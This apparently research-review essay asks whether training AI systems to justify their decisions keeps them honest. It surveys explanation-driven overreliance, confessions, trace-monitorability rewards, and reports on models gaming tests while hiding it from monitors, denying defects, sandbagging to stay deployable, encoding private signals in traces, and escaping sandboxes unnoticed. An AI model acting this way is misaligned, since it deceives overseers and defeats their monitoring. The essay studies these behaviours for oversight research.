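*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments on whether people decide better when they expect to explain themselves, and found that it depends on the audience and the timing. People thought more self-critically when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to justify it to an audience whose views they didn't know. It also helped if they believed the audience was well informed, cared about accuracy and was more interested in how they reached the judgment than in the result. People who knew what the audience thought tended to adopt its view, and those who had already committed to a position mostly looked for arguments to defend it.

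A justification reward can easily create the bad conditions, because a model can learn what its grader likes, and an agent that reports after acting has already committed to its decision. Models aren't people, though, so the comparison may not fully hold.

De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga later compared accountability for process with accountability for results more directly in *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* (2011). They found that process accountability led to better judgments when the right answer was a simple sum of separate factors, but not when the factors interacted. Having to justify their process encouraged people to analyze one factor at a time. Rewarding an AI system's reasons might similarly favor whatever the system can put into words.

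In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be accountable for their outcomes, their process, or both. Those accountable for outcomes made more accurate forecasts than those accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. But process accountability led forecasters to share more useful knowledge, which made observers' forecasts more accurate. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable only for process, and shared knowledge better than those accountable only for outcomes.

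This fits the idea that good reasons may help the reader more than the writer. But the forecasters soon found out whether they had been right, whereas with the log files, the informative result arrives only after someone has changed the disk.

### Do explanations help reviewers catch mistakes?

An explanation can make reviewers agree with an AI more often without making them better at telling when it is right. To distinguish more agreement from better judgment, researchers have to measure separately how often reviewers follow good advice and how often they reject bad advice.

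In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) came close to testing different justifications for the same decision. Their 320 participants read short profiles and predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers used only profiles for which the model made the same prediction in all three styles.

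Explanations didn't significantly change accuracy. People who saw a neutral explanation followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction, and exploratory results suggested that much of the increase came when the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive style didn't raise agreement further, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. About 30% of participants did better than the AI when they saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% for the two persuasive styles, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

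The accuracy result is less reassuring and less precise than it sounds. If people had followed both right and wrong advice 5 points more often, their accuracy would have risen by about 2 points, because most of the advice was right. A study of this size could easily miss a change that small. Still, the study found no sign that explanations helped people spot errors.

The length of an explanation can also mislead people. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked participants to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was right. Longer explanations made participants more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Most participants probably couldn't judge the answers themselves, since many of the questions needed specialist knowledge.

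But changing the wording could also help. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to different answers, then had it use tentative language when confidence was low and firm language when it was high. Readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The explanations influenced readers with or without this change, and they were useful when their tone reflected how likely the answer was to be right.

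### Screening innovations

A field experiment with real applications better shows how this works in an organization. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals submitted to a global health competition. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject the proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. According to an earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), the evaluators included 72 experts, and the rationale was a plausible story about the recommendation, not a view of the model's internal workings.

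Giving a rationale made no difference to how often people followed the AI on objective criteria. On subjective criteria, where they had less to check the AI against, people followed it 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. The effect was similar for experts and non-experts.

The extra agreement didn't improve decisions. Across 3,002 screening decisions, Lane and colleagues found that recommendations with a rationale led to no better results than recommendations without one, and might lead people to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in the 2026 version of the paper, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without a rationale, because evaluators who saw one were too willing to follow mistaken advice to reject. The researchers blame rationales for "substituting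 persuasive text for independent verification".

A mistake here means disagreeing with a panel of four experts, who could be wrong about an early-stage idea. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* found that overall agreement with the AI was about 75% with or without a rationale, compared with 54% for people working alone, so most of the increase came from seeing a recommendation at all. The earlier version also found that evaluators who engaged more closely with the AI's objective reasons for rejection overrode the AI more often, especially when they could see a rationale. A rationale may therefore help the people who examine it while making everyone else more compliant.

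### When reviewers can check the reasons

Explanations have clearly helped in some settings. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people logic problems from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. People who saw the model's explanations followed 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was therefore

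0.60 × 89.2% + 0.40 × 47.5% = 72.5%

People who saw only the model's answer scored 48.5%, less than if they had always followed it. They scored 55.5% with explanations written by experts and 47.0% with the model's estimated probability of being right. The model's reasons helped people use its right answers and catch its mistakes, although people still missed more than half of the mistakes.

The same research points the other way on a different task, where people caught 16.2% of the AI's errors when shown an explanation and 37.5% when shown a probability. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) says the paper first presented this as a "Persuasion Paradox". A later revision reported that the differences in catching errors weren't statistically significant (p = .055) and concluded that no single kind of support works best everywhere.

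The likely reason for the contrast is that a reader can check an argument about a logic problem line by line, because the problem contains everything needed and a bad step is visible. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading task in which checking the AI's explanation was as much work as doing the task, so people accepted its answer. People are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task.

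Explanations also helped in lending. In a field experiment described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. They didn't disagree with it much more often, but they chose better cases to overrule, partly because they could see when the factors were inconsistent. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that visible inconsistencies reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations increased their reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Providing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones.

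A justification with fewer contradictions isn't always more useful to reviewers. A grader would mark down a report that contradicts itself, and training would then remove the contradiction. That helps reviewers if the system has also stopped making the underlying mistake, but if it has only learned to write more consistently, they have lost one of the more useful warning signs.

The reviewer's knowledge also matters. Zewe (2026) reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that, in research on diagnosing skin disease, non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians caught more of its errors. A justification that helps a specialist could still mislead a patient.

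### Experts who repeat the agent's reasons

Expertise protects reviewers less when no answer is clearly right. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyze data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of four analysis choices and the final recommendation, the researchers flipped a coin to decide which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The agent then made the best honest case for that option.

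The specialists followed the agent on 86% of the choices about the analysis, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent's position on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which wasn't statistically significant. But its positions on the earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

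Afterwards, 77% of the specialists justified their choices with the agent's talking points, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Anyone reading their reports would have seen good reasons from qualified people and no sign that a coin flip had determined most of the analysis.

Both options were defensible, so none of these specialists made a mistake in the usual sense. The experiment had no group that saw the agent's preference without its arguments, so it doesn't show how much the arguments themselves mattered. But it does show that a human reviewer's written reasons may not reveal whether the reviewer judged independently, because the agent may have supplied the reasons along with the decision.

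### AI reviewers

Companies increasingly use models to check other models, and fluent explanations can mislead these reviewers too. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges well-written explanations of predictions. The judges reported more confidence but were no more accurate on any of five tasks. Text with no useful content raised their confidence about as much, so they seem to have responded more to the presence of an explanation than to its content.

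In one test, explanations made the judges worse at recognizing when a prediction was unreliable because the case was unlike the model's training data. The faster disk would be a similar case, and an agent's fluent report on it might make an AI reviewer less likely to ask for help.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses a stricter design to isolate the effect of the displayed reasoning. An AI overseer checks restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria, such as price and good service. The correct verdict is fixed, and the evidence always includes the review that exposes a bad recommendation. Only the displayed reasoning and the labels on the evidence change. The paper's subtitle describes the effect as a shift in the overseers' "decision criterion", meaning how much evidence they require before giving a particular verdict. Such a shift changes how often an overseer approves but doesn't necessarily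 make it better at recognizing errors.

### What happens when every report sounds good

So far, the people and models being persuaded had no part in training the system that persuaded them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when training rewards a model for human approval. The trained models became more convincing without becoming more accurate. Evaluators with only a few minutes per task approved incorrect answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 points on programming problems.

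Those models are old now, and evaluators with more time or better tools might have caught more. But later work gives little reason to expect the truth to be more persuasive. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 589 people in which deceptive AI explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Those explanations were deceptive by design, whereas Wen and colleagues' models learned to mislead from the reward alone.

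A simple calculation shows how such training can hurt reviewers even if every decision stays the same. Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time. At first, polished reasons accompany 80% of its right decisions and 20% of its wrong ones, perhaps because it is harder to write a good defense of a mistake. The chance that a decision with polished reasons is right is then

(0.9 × 0.8) ÷ (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.72 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 97%

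For a decision with plain reasons, the chance is 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or about 69%. A busy reviewer can sensibly trust the polished reports and check the rest.

Now suppose training makes polish equally common for right and wrong decisions. Polish then no longer helps a reviewer tell them apart, and the share of polished reports whose decisions are right falls to 90%. A reviewer who still uses the old rule will believe it is 97%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, if this reviewer checks every plain report and finds every error in them.

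| | Reports checked | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 260 | 80 | 20 |
| After training, 80% of all reports polished | 200 | 20 | 80 |
| After training, all reports polished | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Four or five times as many errors get through, but the system appears to have improved because the reviewer does less work and overturns fewer decisions.

Better decisions could make up for this. For the reviewer to miss only 20 errors again, the system would have to be right 97.5% of the time if 80% of all reports are polished, and 98% of the time if every report is. If rewarding better justifications raised accuracy from 90% to 95%, it would look like a success on any test of decisions, but this reviewer would still miss at least twice as many errors as before.

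The harm depends on reviewers continuing to use the old rule, and they can learn not to. A random check of 100 polished reports would find about 3 errors before training and about 10 afterwards. But a company will notice the change only if it keeps checking reports that seem fine and has some way other than reading the reasons to tell which decisions were wrong.

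## Rewarding honest reports instead of appealing reasons

A developer can reward a report for accurately stating why the agent made its decision, even if the reasons are bad. Agent B would then get full marks for writing that it kept the logs because deletion is slow, and agent C would get none for falsely citing the investigators as its reason. B would score higher than C, which wouldn't happen if the grader rewarded good reasons, but B would also score the same as A. An honesty reward therefore reveals B's poor reasons without improving them.

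The hard part of rewarding honest reports is finding out whether they are true. The designs researchers have tried differ mainly in what they measure instead.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a "confession", a report that a model writes after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score trains only the confession and never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on a test keeps the reward for cheating and gets additional reward for admitting it.

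OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks unlike its training and designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, so the share of its misbehavior that it failed to confess must have been higher. If the model had misbehaved half the time, for example, it would have failed to confess to about 9% of its misbehavior.

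In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect that a model that learns to fool the grader of its answers will not also learn to fool the grader of its confessions. Suppose a programming task is so hard that a real solution has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The trick earns more reward on average. Confessing honestly is much easier than solving the task, because the model only has to show how the trick worked. Even if a false denial also succeeds half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward on average as long as the grader accepts the admission more than half the time.

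OpenAI tested this by using the same weak grader for answers and confessions. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. One letter opened with an 11-word sentence labeled "(12)". As training went on, the grader missed more of these failures in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate and eventually disclosed nearly all of the failures. It is easier for a grader to check an admission about one sentence than to find the fault in a whole letter.

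In the follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often said that the misbehavior had made it fail an objective and less often said it was unsure whether the misbehavior had happened.

Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, which measured sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The model had learned that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the confessions that counted as failures, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it did so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but they matter more for justifications because the model left out its reason.

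Confessions would not help much with the log files either. On the slow disk, none of the three agents broke an instruction, so all three could truthfully report that they had complied. The company could ask each agent why it kept the logs, but the grader would then have to check a motive, and Barak and colleagues have some evidence that this is harder. They gave confessions to monitors that had to detect, among other things, whether a hint or bias had influenced a model's answer. In many cases, these monitors did worse than monitors that read the reasoning trace, though confessions sometimes helped.

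### When leaving something out pays better

The argument for confessions depends on the grader accepting true admissions more often than false denials. That is plausible for crude cheating, where the model can point to the line of code responsible, but less so for subtle cheating.

Suppose an agent has tampered with a measurement in a way the grader would detect only 1% of the time. A confession that admits a few trivial faults and omits the tampering then gets full marks 99% of the time. A truthful account of the tampering gets full marks only 95% of the time, because it is long and technical, and the grader misunderstands it and marks it wrong in the other 5% of cases. Training could therefore teach a model to admit the faults a grader can find and leave out the ones reviewers most need to hear about.

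According to OpenAI, a key assumption is that a truthful account is easier to produce than a convincing false one. Its results support this for the misbehavior it tested, where most of the model's failures to confess came from genuine confusion and few from an attempt to mislead. A developer could extend the training by planting subtle faults and rewarding the model for reporting them. The habit of reporting would then have to carry over to faults that nobody had planted.

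Motives are even harder to check, because nothing in the slow-disk run contradicts C's stated reason. The grader would need the result of a rerun on a fast disk.

Confessions have practical advantages. The grader doesn't need to know in advance whether the model misbehaved, so OpenAI could add confessions to all its reinforcement learning tasks instead of only to special tests of honesty. Confessions also worked when the model wrote no reasoning trace. But OpenAI's experiments were small, and confessions report misbehavior without preventing it.

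### Making the trace predict the output

Other designs score the reasoning trace. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a trace for being informative about what the model writes next. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Seeing dark clouds, for example, reduces uncertainty about whether it will rain later in the day.

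The model answers the same prompt several times, and each attempt has a trace and an output. Apart from an adjustment for the output's length, the reward for an attempt is

log (probability of its output after its own trace ÷ average probability of that output after each of the sampled traces)

Suppose an agent attempts the log-file job four times and keeps the logs only once. The probability of keeping them is 0.9 after the trace from that attempt and 0.1 after each of the other three, so the average is 0.3. The reward for the attempt that kept the logs is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If all four traces were vague and the probability was the same after each, the reward would be log 1, which is zero.

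The score comes from the model's own probabilities and needs no labels or monitor, so the model can't learn to evade a particular monitor. It could still develop a private code, for example by starting its trace with "Okay" when it plans to cheat and "Well" when it doesn't. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalize the model for changing how it responds to any given trace, which it would have to do to give an old word a new meaning. They also concentrate training on the less informative traces.

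They tested the method on models whose traces had become less useful. One had learned to pass visible programming tests by cheating and to hide this from a monitor that read its trace. Another had learned from documents to deny product defects to customers and to conceal its reasoning about this. The table gives percentages.

| Test | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Attempts that cheated | 86.3 | 26.6 |
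| | Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4 | 37.4 |
| | False alarms | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Customer support | Denials of a defect | 55.6 | 24.5 |
| | Denials that the monitor caught | 39.5 | 93.1 |

Together, the two changes cut undetected cheating from about 85% of programming attempts to about 17%, and undetected denials from about 34% to 2%. The monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained. Without the penalty for changed responses, the programming model cheated even less, but it wrote less correct code, and the monitor raised false alarms on 20.1% of honest attempts.

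In a third test, a model had learned to write shorter traces that left out reasoning a reader would need. The method restored 56.3% of the lost quality on science questions while keeping 80.2% of the savings in length. It restored only 23.6% on competition mathematics, which the training did not include. The method also helped a model whose traces had not been degraded. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one monitor's balanced accuracy at predicting unsafe responses rose from 60.5% to 70.2%.

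Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can improve its score. In revelation, the model behaves as before, but its reasoning trace now shows what it is doing. In replacement, it shifts to a different combination of reasoning and behavior. Most of the gain in correct code came from replacement, as the model wrote more of the traces that had already led it to correct programs.

This distinction matters for agent C. When all the attempts keep the logs, every trace predicts that decision about equally well, so predicting it earns almost no reward. A trace can still earn reward by predicting the wording of the report. Suppose C's trace mentions only the slow disk and its report mentions only the investigators. C could make the report more predictable by writing in the trace that it plans to cite the investigators, which would expose C. It could also write about the investigators in both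 places. If the trace guides C's decisions, this second change would turn C into A. If C decides without the trace, the change would remove the last written sign of its real reason.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives some reason to worry about the second possibility. It reports that ordinary training on outcomes can make traces more monitorable, but when monitorability was higher, the model often attended less to the trace and more to the prompt as it wrote its answer. (Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text.) A trace and an answer can match because both come from the same prompt, even if the trace did little to produce the answer.

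### Removing reasoning written after the answer is settled

In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) look for reasoning that comes too late to affect a model's answer. They cut off the model's reasoning trace after each step, much as Lanham and colleagues did, to find when it can first give the right answer. They count everything the model writes after that point as "reasoning theater".

Testing every step like this during training would be slow, so the researchers train a probe, a small classifier that detects theater from a model's internal activity. They run the new model's text through a frozen copy of the original model and apply the probe to that copy's activity. An attempt with too much theater gets no reward, even if its answer is right.

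This provides a training signal even when every decision is correct. If the probe rejects one of four correct attempts, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the three accepted attempts each get an advantage of about +0.58. The method sets the rejected attempt's advantage to zero, so training reinforces the accepted attempts without directly penalizing the theater in the rejected one.

On competitive programming problems, the share of attempts that the probe flagged fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. On tasks that used software tools, the share of flagged planning steps fell only from 52.7% to 46.8%. The other two sets of questions had little theater to begin with. Simply penalizing long answers made the programming attempts shorter but raised the flagged share to 37.4%.

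A model trained against a probe might just learn to fool it. Parekh and Goyal checked by stopping the trained model's traces again and comparing the results with the probe's scores. The probe still separated theater from useful reasoning perfectly. A separate AI judge that never saw the scores rated 73% of the new programming attempts as faithful, up from 49%. These are good signs, but each version of the model was trained only once. The effect on accuracy is unclear. The filtered model did better at its best point during training, but it solved 24 of 131 problems in the final test, compared with 28 for the ordinary model.

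The method measures when reasoning happens, and Parekh and Goyal say it doesn't test whether the reasoning caused the answer. C could score perfectly by writing one sentence about the investigators, deciding to keep the logs and writing nothing more. A might lean from the start towards keeping the logs, then check who needs them. The method would count that check as theater, although a careful agent should make it. The method also can't score a report that an agent writes after acting, because all of it comes after the decision.

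### Rewarding a model for depending on its reasoning

A more direct idea is to reward a model when its reasoning changes its decision. Mendi and Bent (2026) tried this in *Why2Speak* with an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Only about 13% of the moments called for speaking, so, as with the log files, the right decision was often to do nothing.

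The model earned 1 for a right decision and nothing for a wrong one. In one version, it earned a further 0.3 for a right decision if cutting its reasoning short would have changed that decision. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives both actions equal weight, the model scored 0.536 before this training, 0.520 after training on decisions alone and 0.549 with the bonus. Repeating the same training with different random seeds produced larger differences than these. The bonus also didn't make the model depend more on its reasoning, although it rewarded that dependence.

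The test behind the bonus was probably part of the problem. Without any reasoning, this model spoke at almost every opportunity, including 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Cutting its reasoning short pushed it back towards speaking almost every time, whatever the missing text contained. Replacing the missing text with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more decisions. A model could therefore earn the bonus if its decisions depended on having some text in the space for reasoning, even if they didn't depend on its content. Mendi and Bent offer this as one explanation of the failure, but their results don't show that the model learned to do it.

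Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to the original ones than filler did, so the content had some influence. A better reward would depend only on that difference.

The model also got better at naming the right kind of reason to speak, such as a factual error that needed correcting. It did so 37.8% of the time before training, 42.5% after training on decisions alone and 47.4% with the bonus. A grader reading the reasons would have seen an improvement, but Mendi and Bent found no evidence that the reasons had become more faithful.

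### Explanations from which others can infer the decision

In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) score an explanation by whether someone else can work out the decision from it. The model that writes the explanation sees the situation but not the decision, so it can't just repeat the decision. Other models read the explanation and estimate how likely each possible decision is. The reward is higher when they rate the actual decision as more likely, and each sentence gets credit for how much it raises that probability. Because the estimates are noisy, Yang and colleagues train another model to correct them before using them as rewards.

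They tested this on units in the computer game StarCraft II and on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o inferred the game decisions from 76.4% of the explanations, compared with 58.2% for a model trained only to imitate good explanations and 72.2% for the best alternative. In a small test on math problems, people inferred the right answer 89.2% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the best alternative they saw.

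The obvious way to cheat is to state the decision in the explanation. Yang and colleagues checked this by hiding any explicit mention of the decision, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points. An explanation can still point to the decision without stating it. In one legal question, a customer slips on an egg roll in a restaurant, and the correct option is that she can recover damages because the egg roll had been on the floor "for a substantial period of time". In the explanation, the egg roll "was present for a substantial time". That is the relevant legal fact, but a reader could also find the answer by matching the words.

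Even without such hints, this reward would score A, B and C the same, because a reader of any of their reports would infer that the agent kept the logs. Yang and colleagues' explanations also come from a separate model that has no access to the agent's decision process, so at best they are consistent with the agent's behavior.

A small change would make this reward measure predictiveness instead. The third party could predict what the agent will do on a fast disk, and the developer could then run the agent to check the prediction.

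### How readable reasoning stands in late 2026

Several of these designs work only if the trace reflects how the model decides. That was safer to assume in March 2026, when Korbak, Carroll and their colleagues found that models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two abilities that make traces less reliable: solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and controlling what a trace contains. Models that predict text better after their initial training can do more without a trace, and some changes in model design also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over the trace. OpenAI's researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. The growing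 ability to solve problems without a trace is especially hard to avoid, because predicting text better is one of the main ways developers improve models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion in December from testing models before release. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands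 of words.

Watching only what a model does is not a full substitute for honest reports. AISI tested models in simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach, using a monitor that saw the model's actions but not its reasoning. In the least protected of these sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

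Direct training pressure on traces can increase the share of reward hacks that go unmentioned. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run where that share rose from 11.2% to 36.4% under such pressure. In a comparable run without the pressure, the share stayed about the same.

If a model can give the right answer before writing anything, Parekh and Goyal's filter would count its whole trace as theater. The easiest way for the model to score well would be to write almost nothing, leaving a monitor little to read. The mutual-information reward could still make a trace predict the output, but the more a model can decide without its trace, the less a matching trace reveals about its reasons. Anwar and colleagues tested models that had deliberately damaged traces or were fairly small, so nobody yet knows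 how well their method would work on the strongest models.

Confessions and reconstruction rewards don't need a trace, so they may stay useful for longer. But they need a grader who can check the report against something other than its wording, such as a rerun on a changed case. AISI found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, so even reruns may mislead.

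| Design | What earns the reward | What checks it | Main result | How the score could rise without more honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confessions | An accurate, complete report of broken instructions | A reward model | Unconfessed violations in 4.4% of cases | Admitting small faults and omitting ones the grader can't find |
| Mutual information | A trace that predicts the model's output | The model's own probabilities | Monitor caught 37.4% of cheating, up from 1.4% | A private code, or a trace that matches a misleading report |
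| Probe filter | A right answer with little reasoning after it is settled | A probe of a frozen model | Flagged programming attempts fell from 26.7% to 7.6% | Rationalizing before the answer, or writing almost nothing |
| Dependence bonus | A right decision that changes when the reasoning stops early | Rerunning the model with shortened reasoning | No measurable gain | Needing some text, whatever it contains |
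| Reconstruction | An explanation that reveals the decision | Models that infer the decision | People inferred 89.2% of answers, against 63.5% for the best alternative | Hinting at the decision, or giving other reasons that point to it |
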